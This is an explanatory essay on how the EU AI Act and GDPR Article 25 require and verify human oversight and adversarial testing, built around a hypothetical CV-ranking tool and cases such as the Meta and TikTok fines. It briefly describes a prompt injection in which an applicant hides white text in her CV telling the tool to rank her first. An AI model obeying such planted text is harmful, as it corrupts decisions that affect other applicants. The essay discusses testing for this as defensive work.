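# How requirements for human oversight and adversarial testing of AI systems are specified and verified at the design stage

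## The two controls and the rules that require them

Human oversight and adversarial testing are two ways of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system from doing harm. Human oversight means that people watch the system while it is in use, with the knowledge, time and power to correct or stop it. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means that people try to make the system fail or cause harm, usually before its release, so that its makers can fix the faults. Neither practice began with AI. Pilots supervise autopilots, and companies have long paid hackers to test their networks by breaking into them. The legal requirements are newer. A by-design duty is a legal duty to build a protection into a system before anyone uses it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, states such duties for both controls more fully than any other law.

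A hypothetical software company sells employers a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool reads each CV, scores the applicant and shows a recruiter the list with the highest scores first. The recruiter decides whom to invite and can overrule the ranking. In this example, 400 people apply for one nursing post. The tool may fail to recognise a foreign diploma and score a qualified nurse as unqualified. It may mark down parents returning to work because people with employment gaps were rarely hired in the past decisions it learned from. Or an applicant may hide a line of white text in her CV, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the tool to rank her first.

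The recruiter can catch the misread diploma only if she opens that application and knows the diploma. If the tool ranks the nurse 350th, the recruiter will probably never open it. The penalty for employment gaps is even harder for her to see, because it shows only across hundreds of applications and she reads them one at a time. A tester can look for it before the tool goes on sale, by feeding in pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap and comparing the scores. The same tester can plant hidden instructions in many forms and record which ones work. But no tester will think of every diploma the tool may encounter, and the recruiter is the last person who can catch the errors that testing misses. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* uses hiring to illustrate the underlying difficulty, which is that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision and so struggle to establish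 whether it put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

### Feature, process or result

A legislator who wants the recruiter to have real control over the ranking, or the tool to withstand manipulation, can require a feature, a process or a result.

A rule that requires a feature might specify one button that lets the recruiter reorder the list and another that stops the ranking. To counter manipulation, it might require the tool to strip invisible text from a CV before scoring it. The checker opens the software, presses the buttons and uploads a CV containing invisible text. This takes minutes, and two checkers will nearly always agree. The weakness of such a rule is that the software can satisfy it even if recruiters never press the buttons.

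A rule that requires a process might oblige the company to attack the tool with hidden instructions before each release, record its method and findings, and correct the faults. The checker reads the records: the test plan, the dates, the testers' qualifications, and the list of faults and what the company did about each. Such rules suit dangers that nobody can list in advance, which is one reason they are common in safety law. However, careless and careful tests produce much the same records, and only a checker who understands the method can tell them apart.

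A rule that demands a result lets the company choose how to achieve it. It might require that recruiters using the tool notice 80 per cent of wrongly ranked applicants, or that no more than one hidden instruction in a hundred moves an applicant up the list. The checker then has to run a trial, which costs money, or examine one that somebody else ran. To test the recruiters, the trial would take applications that experts have already ranked, add known errors and count how many the recruiters find. Someone must also decide what counts as a wrong ranking, which recruiters take part and how hard the errors should be to spot, and a company that fails will dispute those decisions.

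Actual laws mix the three, and legislators sometimes move from one to another. The AI Act originally obliged organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", which leaned towards requiring a result. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, and added that nobody has to "guarantee any specific level" of it in any individual. Their stated reason was the burden, particularly on smaller companies. The same regulation also contains a rule that comes closer to requiring a result. It bans the sale of AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems never intended for this if the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider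 lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The safeguards are features, but their adequacy is judged by a result. Nobody can know whether an outcome is reproducible without trying to produce it, so the ban gives providers a reason to do adversarial testing, although it does not require any.

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking, with evidence, that a system or process meets a stated requirement. Validation means checking that it serves its purpose for the people who use it. Suppose the stop button works perfectly, but the employer gives the recruiter ten minutes for 400 applications, so she invites the top ten. The tool passes verification but provides no real human control. Or suppose the rule requires 500 recorded attacks and the company runs all 500 in English, while a third of the applicants write in Polish or Turkish. The company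 has met the requirement but hasn't tested attacks in the languages those applicants use.

Rules about features and processes are easy to verify, but they leave the most room for a gap between meeting the requirement and achieving what the legislator wants. A rule about results narrows this gap, because it describes the wanted result directly, but does not close it. Recruiters who find 80 per cent of the errors in a trial may find far fewer in everyday work, when nobody is measuring their performance. What a regulator learns from a successful verification therefore depends heavily on how well the requirement was written.

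### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, assigns duties by role. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, in this example the software company. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, here the employer. The overseer is the person the employer assigns to oversee the tool, here the recruiter. Article 14 requires the provider to build the tool so that a person can oversee it. The employer has to find a competent person and give her the authority to act, and if either the provider or the employer fails, the other can do little to make up for it.

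The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists dangerous uses, including credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment, for which the European Commission expressly names CV-sorting software. The applicant-ranking tool is covered by this annex. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. According to the European Parliament and Council, the requirements for high-risk systems address risks including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attacks by third parties. A provider will find it hard to show that its system resists attacks without testing it against them.

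General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can be used for many tasks. The Act covers them in a separate chapter and regulates them by capability, whatever their eventual use. It requires providers of the most capable models, which it treats as a "systemic risk", to follow a process of conducting and documenting adversarial testing.

Both regimes apply when a company builds a high-risk system, such as a ranking tool, on someone else's general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments require the model's supplier and the tool's provider to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider will get. An employer that turns an ordinary chatbot product into a ranking tool becomes a provider itself. The original provider must then share its technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and open the system for testing,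 unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to change its product into a high-risk system. Without such access, a tester can only attack the system from the outside.

### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are deliberately broad. The European Ombudsman explains that since 1985, EU legislators have limited many product laws to essential requirements under what they call the New Approach. The technical detail goes into harmonised standards, which three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) develop at the European Commission's request. The standards for AI are developed by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC whose experts come from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not draft the standards.

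After the standards bodies publish a standard, it gains legal effect under the Act only if the European Commission finds that it accurately reflects the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. An annex shows which clause of the standard corresponds to which requirement of the Act. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Providers may instead show compliance in another way, but without this presumption.

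The presumption depends on verification against the standard. If a future standard on oversight required only a working override button, the maker of the ranking tool could install one and claim the presumption. An authority that saw recruiters approve every list unread would then have to prove that the design still fell short of the Act. The choice to require a feature, a process or a result would therefore largely determine the outcome of the case.

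The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including human oversight, risk management, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. Adversarial testing is not a separate area and has to be covered under the others. Existing international standards do not necessarily fill the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, helps organisations set up an AI management system, but the Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act and therefore requested a new standard.

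### The calendar and the missing standards

The high-risk duties should have started to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June. The act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, bears the date of 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates are now these:

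| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, at first without fines for their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed uses, including recruitment |
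| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The Commission and national authorities began to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The duty to test the most capable general-purpose models adversarially is therefore already enforceable, but the duty to design the ranking tool for human oversight is still a year away.

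In the recitals to the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to missing standards and the late creation of national authorities. They also argue that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs without justification. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the August 2025 deadline set in a revised request.

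They have since finished one, EN 18286:2026, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first standard in support of the Act. It sets out how organisations that provide AI systems in any sector should define, run and maintain a quality management system. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when, according to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published the reference in the Official Journal. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, welcomed the standard because it turns legal requirements into verifiable processes, and noted that it deals with human oversight and cybersecurity, among other things. But these are processes inside a company. The maker of the ranking tool can use the standard to show that it handles oversight and security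 in an orderly way, but not that a recruiter can in fact correct the ranking. The standard for human oversight was still under development on 21 October, along with all the others.

The European Parliament's research service notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, and instead referred providers to a voluntary code of practice. Following the code helps a provider show compliance but does not create a presumption of conformity.

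The drafting of the remaining standards has become contentious, which is unsurprising given that organisations outside the legislature write texts with this much legal weight. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the postponement solves anything. She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendments more cosmetic than real, and concludes that the EU has only gained time. On human oversight, the amending regulation supports her view of the amendments, since it leaves the wording of Article 14 unchanged. For regulated products, however, the Commission can limit individual requirements, including oversight,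 where product law already protects people equally well. The oversight duty for the ranking tool is the same as before but applies sixteen months later.

Under the later date, a high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its provider significantly changes the design. If one unit has been lawfully sold by then, the exemption also covers every later unit of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using an old ranking tool indefinitely. Because companies update software constantly, the exemption may be short-lived in practice, but that depends largely on whether authorities treat a retrained ranking model as a significant change.

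## Data protection by design in privacy law and its enforcement

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have no enforcement record yet, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has imposed a by-design duty since it began to apply on 25 May 2018. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into whatever they do with personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The duty also covers systems that were already running when the GDPR began to apply, and regulators have imposed fines of hundreds of millions of euros under it.

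### From privacy by design to Article 25

Data protection by design goes back to Ann Cavoukian, who developed "privacy by design" in the 1990s and promoted it as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada. She argued that complaints and penalties come too late, because by then a company has already collected or exposed the data. In 1995 the Ontario commissioner's office and the Dutch data protection authority published a joint report on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a service work with less information about its users. In 2009 Cavoukian condensed her approach into seven principles. Under six of them, organisations should prevent privacy failures in advance, make privacy the default setting, embed it in the design, protect data from collection to deletion, be open with outsiders and respect users. The remaining principle is that none of this need reduce functionality.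 The world's privacy commissioners endorsed privacy by design at their 2010 conference in Jerusalem.

The privacy by design principles do not state how much protection is enough or how an outsider could measure it. This did little harm while privacy by design was voluntary advice. EU law at the time went little further, since the 1995 Data Protection Directive mentioned protective measures at the design stage only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding on its own.

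*I v Finland* (2008) shows why the design stage matters legally. A nurse with HIV, who was also a patient at the hospital where she worked, suspected that colleagues had read her file. The hospital's system kept a record of only the five most recent consultations of a file, and recorded the department instead of the person, so nobody could establish afterwards who had read hers. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had violated her right to private life because the hospital had not secured its records against unauthorised access. Lee Bygrave's *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017) treats this ruling as part of the legal foundation of Article 25 of the GDPR.

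### Who must do what, and when

Article 25 binds the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. An employer that uses the applicant-ranking tool is the controller, even though it often had no part in designing the tool. The software company is a producer, and Article 25 does not bind producers. If the company also runs the tool on its own servers for the employer, it becomes a processor, but the employer is still responsible for the design of the processing.

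The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) treat purchasing as part of design. The Board brings together the national privacy regulators, and its guidelines set out how they interpret the law. In the Board's view, an employer that buys off-the-shelf software should assess its risks and switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the purpose. Small businesses have the same duty as multinationals. A small employer can refuse to buy a badly designed ranking tool but can rarely get the vendor to rebuild it.

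The duty begins when the controller determines the means of processing, from the general architecture down to the layout of a screen, and continues for as long as the processing lasts. The European Data Protection Board expects regular reviews because both the risks and the available technology change. It expects the same for systems older than the GDPR.

At each of these moments the controller must have "appropriate technical and organisational measures" in place that implement the GDPR's data protection principles effectively. The principles include fairness, transparency, accuracy, security, data minimisation (using no more data than the purpose needs) and storage limitation (keeping data no longer than necessary). Almost anything can count as a measure. The Board's examples range from pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, to basic staff training. The Board considers a measure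 appropriate if it is suited to implementing the principles effectively, so the requirement that measures be appropriate adds little to the requirement that they be effective.

Article 25 also lists what the controller must take into account when it chooses the measures:

- **State of the art.** The European Data Protection Board borrows a scale from a 1978 ruling of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. The state of the art lies above the generally accepted rules of technology and below the frontier of scientific research. It corresponds to the most effective technology available on the market. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while they remain encrypted, illustrates the upper boundary. *Regulating AI by Design*, a training text for data protection professionals, describes it as still too complex and resource-hungry for widespread use.
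- **Cost.** This includes staff time. A controller may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but in the Board's reading it may not plead cost as a reason for having no effective measure.
- **Nature, scope, context and purpose.** Ranking job applicants involves a marked imbalance of power, which calls for more protection than a newsletter's mailing list does.
- **Risk.** The controller must identify what could happen to people's rights, how likely it is and how severe it would be, and must do so for the particular processing at hand even if it follows a recognised standard.

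None of these factors comes with a number or a ranking. Two careful employers could weigh them differently and install different safeguards, and a regulator might accept both.

Article 25(2) sets a separate, narrower duty on default settings. By default, a controller may process only the personal data that each specific purpose requires. This limits how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes them, how long it keeps them and who can access them. Personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person concerned acts to allow it. For the ranking tool, this would rule out a default setting that keeps every rejected CV forever or shows all applications to every manager in the company.

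### How a company shows that its measures work

The European Data Protection Board describes effectiveness as central to the duty in Article 25. It concludes that the article prescribes no specific measure, and that controllers must be able to demonstrate that the measures they chose achieve the intended effect. The Board suggests demonstrating this with key performance indicators, which the controller selects to show how far it has met a data protection objective. These can be quantitative, such as false positive rates, the number of complaints or the time taken to respond to people who exercise their rights, or qualitative, such as expert assessments.

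Storage limitation can readily be turned into a specification that an engineer can build to and an inspector can test. Suppose the employer decides that it needs the files of rejected applicants for six months, in case somebody challenges the decision. It sets the tool to delete them automatically after that, and then counts the files kept past the limit, including copies in backups. If 12 of 399 remain, the measure has failed for 3 per cent of the rejected applicants, and the employer has to find out why.

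Fairness has no indicator that is as easy to count, and some indicators mislead. Complaints may fall because the service has improved or because applicants do not know that a tool ranked them. The controller also chooses its own indicators and may be tempted to pick flattering ones. The Board allows a controller to explain why it considers its measures effective instead of using indicators, but that explanation only records the controller's reasoning, which can be thorough and still be wrong about what happens in use.

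The European Data Protection Board accepts that recognised standards and codes of conduct can indicate the state of the art, but the controller must verify that the measures suit its own processing. Under Article 25(3) of the GDPR, an approved certification can serve as one element in demonstrating compliance. Article 25 has no equivalent of the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard creates under the AI Act, so a controller that fully complies with a standard may still have to justify its measures.

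### What regulators have faulted

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has made some of the most important decisions on Article 25, because several large technology companies have their EU headquarters there. In November 2022 it fined Meta €265 million over tools that helped people find their acquaintances on Facebook and Instagram. Users could upload a phone's contact list, and the tools would return the accounts that matched the numbers. Scrapers, who collect data from websites automatically, uploaded vast quantities of numbers and recorded which accounts came back. In April 2021 a data set covering about 533 million Facebook users, with phone numbers attached to names, appeared online.

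The regulator examined the tools as they stood between May 2018 and September 2019. It found breaches of Article 25(1), because Meta's safeguards had not protected the data effectively against such misuse, and of Article 25(2), because of the settings that determined who could find a person. Besides the fine, it issued a reprimand and ordered remedial measures. The fine rested on Article 25 alone, which is rare. Because the data had leaked, the regulator started with proof that outsiders had got past the safeguards on an enormous scale, which inspectors seldom have. It is much less certain that a regulator reading Meta's documentation in 2018 would have found the same weakness.

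The Irish Data Protection Commission relied on a different kind of evidence in *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2023), which covers the accounts of children aged 13 to 17 in the last five months of 2020. The regulator used the platform's settings, TikTok's terms of service and privacy policy, its written answers to several rounds of questions, and an expert report that TikTok submitted late in the procedure. Much of the case concerned one registration screen. Users could choose to "Go Private" or skip the question, and skipping it made the account public, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald describes in *Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €345 million over GDPR infringements*. Anyone could then view the videos a child posted.

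The regulator also faulted Family Pairing, a feature that let an adult link an account to a child's and change some of the child's settings. TikTok did not verify that the adult was a parent or guardian. In its final decision, the Data Protection Commission (2023) found breaches of both parts of Article 25, of the principles of data minimisation, security and fairness, and of the duties to inform users. It reprimanded TikTok, ordered it to comply within three months and fined it a total of €345 million. Compliance Week attributes €165 million of the fines to Articles 5 and 25 and €180 million to failures of transparency.

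The same case produced no finding that TikTok's age checks breached Article 25. TikTok allowed only users aged 13 and over, and the Irish regulator's draft decision had found that its approach to verifying this complied with the article. The Italian authority objected, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Board had serious doubts, as it considered the check at registration easy to circumvent and the later checks insufficiently systematic. But the Board concluded that it did not have enough information to decide whether TikTok had breached Article 25(1). The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the Irish regulator did find a breach of the general duty in Article 24 to take appropriate measures, because TikTok's impact assessment had ignored the risk of children under 13 getting onto the platform.

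The public default was a feature that the regulator could see on the screen. Assessing the age check's results was harder, because it required knowing how many younger children got past it and what better methods the market offered in late 2020. A regulator investigating years later depends on measurements the company may never have made. The practical remedy would be to require those measurements from the start, which Article 25 does not explicitly do.

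According to IAPP's *Key points of the DPC's GDPR decision on TikTok and children's data*, the Irish regulator had already found public-by-default accounts for children incompatible with Article 25 in a 2022 decision on Instagram. After two such decisions, the maker of a social network for teenagers knows not to make their accounts public by default. Decisions in individual cases can thus make a vague duty precise, but only slowly and one design choice at a time. TikTok objected that the criticisms concerned features from three years earlier, and it went to court. *TikTok fined €345M over children's default settings*, an entry in an online tracker of privacy cases, records that the regulator's register still listed the fine as pending appeal on 21 September 2026, almost six years after the period in question.

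More recent decisions are not always as informative. On 5 June 2026 the Italian authority fined the telephone company Wind Tre €16.7 million for unlawful telemarketing and other infringements. The notice reproduced by Europrivacy, a certification scheme, cites eight GDPR articles, including Articles 25 and 32, but engineers can learn little from a bare citation of Article 25.

In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU derived specific duties from the GDPR's accountability rules, including Article 25. An advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had copied it. The Court held that the operator was a controller and that prompt removal after a complaint was not enough. Before publication,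 the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person they describe. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show the described person's explicit consent or another legal ground. The Court left the choice of technology to the operator.

### Is the duty too vague to build to?

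Long before these cases, critics doubted that engineers could work with such a duty. In *Privacy by Design*, Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good (2013) re-examined ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook and concluded that known principles of engineering and usability could have prevented all ten. They argued that someone has to translate privacy principles into specific software requirements, preferably tied to a metric. They saw competing business interests, which often win out over privacy, as the main obstacle, and therefore wanted regulators to give much clearer guidance. A vague duty makes this problem worse, because an engineer who asks for a costly safeguard cannot point to a rule that plainly requires it.

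Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes (2014) wrote *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded* while the GDPR was still a draft. They examined the most literal reading of privacy by design, in which software itself enforces the legal rules, and found it unworkable. Legal rules contain exceptions and open terms whose application depends on circumstances. For example, the rule that employers delete rejected applicants' files after six months is simple to program, but an employer sued by an applicant needs her file for its defence. Legal aims can also conflict. *Regulating AI by Design* points out that keeping less data can leave an organisation unable to give people the information they are entitled to about its decisions. Koops and Leenes concluded that the GDPR's privacy by design provision should foster the right attitude among those who develop and run systems, rather than aim at automatic compliance.

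Bygrave, writing after the GDPR's adoption, criticised Article 25 for leaving its methods and limits unclear, not communicating directly with the engineers who build information systems, and giving companies too little incentive to build privacy in. The maximum fines partly reflect this weak incentive. A company that breaches Article 25 faces a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and these limits are half those for breaching the basic principles.

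Defenders of the open wording reply that it allows the duty to follow technology. The European Data Protection Board calls the state of the art a "dynamic concept", and a measure that was once adequate may become inadequate without any change in the law. According to the law firm Noerr, the Board applied this to age checks in the TikTok case and required controllers to review regularly whether their checks were still appropriate. If legislators had prescribed one method of checking ages in 2016, the law would have protected companies that kept using it after children had learned to get round it.

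The reply is a convincing defence of leaving the technique open, but it does not explain why the law should also leave open how well the technique must work. A rule could allow any kind of age check but require the company to measure how many younger children get through, or cap that number. Such a rule would survive changes in technology, and it would have given the Board a firmer basis for assessing TikTok's age checks. The objection from Koops and Leenes limits this approach, since no threshold captures fairness as a whole. But it leaves plenty of room for partial specifications, such as deletion deadlines, access rights and error rates, to supplement judgement.

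### The duty to test security measures

The GDPR names testing in one place, Article 32, which requires appropriate security for personal data. The article has qualifiers much like those in Article 25 and binds processors as well as controllers. Among the measures to take where appropriate, Article 32(1)(d) includes a process for "regularly testing, assessing and evaluating the effectiveness" of security measures. This is a rule about a process, but the process has to examine a result. It also covers organisational measures, so a company might test whether its staff give passwords to a caller who claims to be from the IT department.

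The provision does not specify how often to test, what method to use, or who should do the testing. A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, is one way to comply, and a careful review of access rights may be another. The provision also covers only security. A software company that runs the ranking tool for employers would have to consider testing whether an applicant can make it disclose other people's CVs. Paragraph 1(d) does not cover whether the tool's default settings are fair to applicants, though this may be important under Article 25.

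*Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) concerned a cyberattack on Bulgaria's revenue agency that exposed the data of more than six million people. The Court of Justice held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. Courts must examine the measures themselves and how they suited the risks, but the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. It can submit records of regular testing and of the problems it corrected as evidence. If it has never tested, it has to argue from the design alone, even though an attack on that design has already succeeded.

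## Whether the by-design duty carries over to AI

The AI Act follows the example of privacy law. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) described the design requirements in the Commission's 2021 proposal as continuing a trend begun by Article 25 of the GDPR. But asking a software company to make a setting private by default is very different from asking it to keep a recruiter attentive, and a duty that works for the first may not work for the second.

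The argument for extending the duty to human oversight and adversarial testing rests on four premises:

1. The maker can build the protection into the system. Otherwise the duty falls on somebody who cannot fulfil it.
2. Someone can judge its effect before the system is in use. The point of acting at the design stage is to prevent harm, and evidence that arrives afterwards comes too late for that.
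3. The protection still works after updates and in new settings. Companies change software constantly, while a check before sale covers a single version.
4. An outsider can see whether the protection is there. Without this, a regulator has to take the company's word for it.

The table applies the premises to two features, a person's attention and an exercise.

| | Maker can build it | Effect is clear before use | Lasts through updates and new settings | Outsider can see it |
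|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account that is private by default | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Stop function | Yes | Mostly, but what is safe depends on the setting | Mostly, less so in linked systems | Yes |
| Attentive reviewer | Only the conditions for attention | Only through a costly trial | No, it varies with staffing and workload | Only by observing people at work |
| Red-team exercise | No, it is an activity | Partly | No, it covers one version | Only its records |

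### Default settings and stop buttons

A private default is a single setting, which an inspector can check by opening a new account and viewing it from another one. The inspector can repeat this check after every update. The default may be unsuitable in a new context, such as a professional network whose users want employers to find them, but it still does what its maker built it to do.

A stop function is nearly as simple. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. Recital 73 adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override. In the applicant-ranking tool, a tester can press the button and check whether the ranking stops and the applications remain available to the recruiter.

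A safe state is harder to define when AI systems depend on each other. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. An anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm both use that estimate, and a system that allocates beds uses the alarm's output. Schnurr argues that an update that makes the risk estimates more accurate can make the alarm less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm. A doctor who halts the risk estimator also affects the alarm, because the alarm loses the figure that sets its thresholds. The estimator's maker may not know that the hospital has connected the two.

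AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, strain the premises further. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries at deployment, fairly stable risks and clearly divided responsibilities, and that agents undermine all of these assumptions. If the ranking tool also wrote to applicants, a stop button would prevent the next rejection letter but could not recall the 300 already sent. The maker could solve this by having the tool hold letters back for a day, so the protection can still be built in, but it takes more than a stop button.

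### The attentive reviewer

If the employer gives its recruiter two hours for the 400 nursing applications, she has 18 seconds for each. With two eight-hour days, she would have 2.4 minutes for each. The software is the same in both cases, and its maker does not control how long she gets or how many people apply.

The AI Act divides the work accordingly. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign trained people and support them, but leaves it free to organise its own resources. Neither article limits how many applications one recruiter may handle.

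The best argument for applying a duty to build to a recruiter's attention is that design can make attention much easier, although it also depends on conditions at the employer's office. The tool could withhold its score until the recruiter has noted her own impression, mix some low-ranked applications into those she has to open, and prevent her from approving a whole list with one click. An inspector can check all three features. The provider can also influence the workload, because Article 14 allows it to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions capped a recruiter at 30 applications an hour, the employer would have to plan its staffing around the cap.

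This reply only partly succeeds. It is unclear whether such a cap could override the employer's freedom to organise its resources, and a vendor that advertises faster hiring has little reason to write one. A recruiter can also sit through a forced pause without thinking about the applicant. Nor does more time remove her biases. *Regulating AI by Design* notes that overseers often override outputs that look wrong to them and defer to those that match their prejudices.

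Whether an overseer will pay attention is also difficult to judge in advance. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of how effective the oversight is. A checklist can establish that the tool withholds its score. Only a trial with people can show whether they notice more errors as a result, and the people in the trial will not be the ones who later use the tool at each customer. A provider could make the trial more realistic by using real vacancies, but, as Schnurr explains, the Act's exemption for research and testing before sale excludes testing in real-world conditions, for which high-risk systems have a separate route with its own conditions. Before sale, then, a provider can mostly show that its design gives an overseer a fair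 chance to pay attention. The employer and the regulator are left to judge whether she does so once the tool is in use.

The duty can still have consequences when no design would meet the requirement. *Regulating AI by Design* gives the example of a scholarship allocation tool that would discriminate unlawfully however it was designed. The necessary design measure is then not to build or use it. The same reasoning would apply to a ranking tool if trials showed that recruiters miss most of its serious errors at any workload an employer would pay for.

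### The red-team exercise

If testers spend two weeks trying to push weak applications to the top of the list, their work leaves a record but does not itself change the tool. If the company repairs a fault they found, the repair becomes part of the product, but an outsider who examines the tool still cannot tell whether anyone ever attacked it. A requirement to run such tests is therefore closer to the GDPR's duty to test security measures regularly than to its duty to build protection in.

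Almada (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*. The paper recommends quality management processes and recalls of dangerous software to limit the long-term risks of by-design laws, but does not count either as a design requirement.

Defenders of a by-design duty could answer that a law can require a process from the outset as easily as a feature. Article 25 of the GDPR already covers organisational measures such as staff training. Starting early also has practical value, because a company that learns during development that hidden text can raise an applicant's ranking can still change how the tool reads files, whereas after the sale it may only be able to add a filter.

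This is a good answer, but it changes what the law has to specify. The law can require a stop button by describing the finished product, but to require a testing exercise it has to settle which version the testers attack, what access they get, what the company must do with the findings and when it must repeat the work. Some of the conditions for good testing are still product features. The maker can build a tool that logs its operations and keeps old versions available, so that a later tester can reproduce an attack.

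### When a change calls for new evidence

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, an updated system needs a new conformity assessment if the update is a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 mentions a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

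Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds an analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Schnurr finds several smaller changes harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past twelve months of applications.
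- It adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version.

The lower cut-off lengthens the shortlist, so the recruiter has less time for each person on it. The new model may respond quite differently to hidden instructions, and the old red-team results would then be of little use.

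Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr summarises, manufacturers do not have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification has not affected. This is sensible for a lift, but when a ranking model is retrained, it is often impossible to know which aspects have changed without testing them.

Schnurr also points out that the provider can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broad definition means that fewer later changes count as unforeseen. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from infrequent reassessment, gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. The observation is more credible because it goes against their interests by showing a way for providers to avoid the duty.

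In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including changes to human oversight. Schnurr also cites draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that guidance, an assessor considers whether an update creates new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The same criterion could determine when a company has to repeat a red-team exercise, even if the change does not require a new conformity assessment.

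### Who is bound

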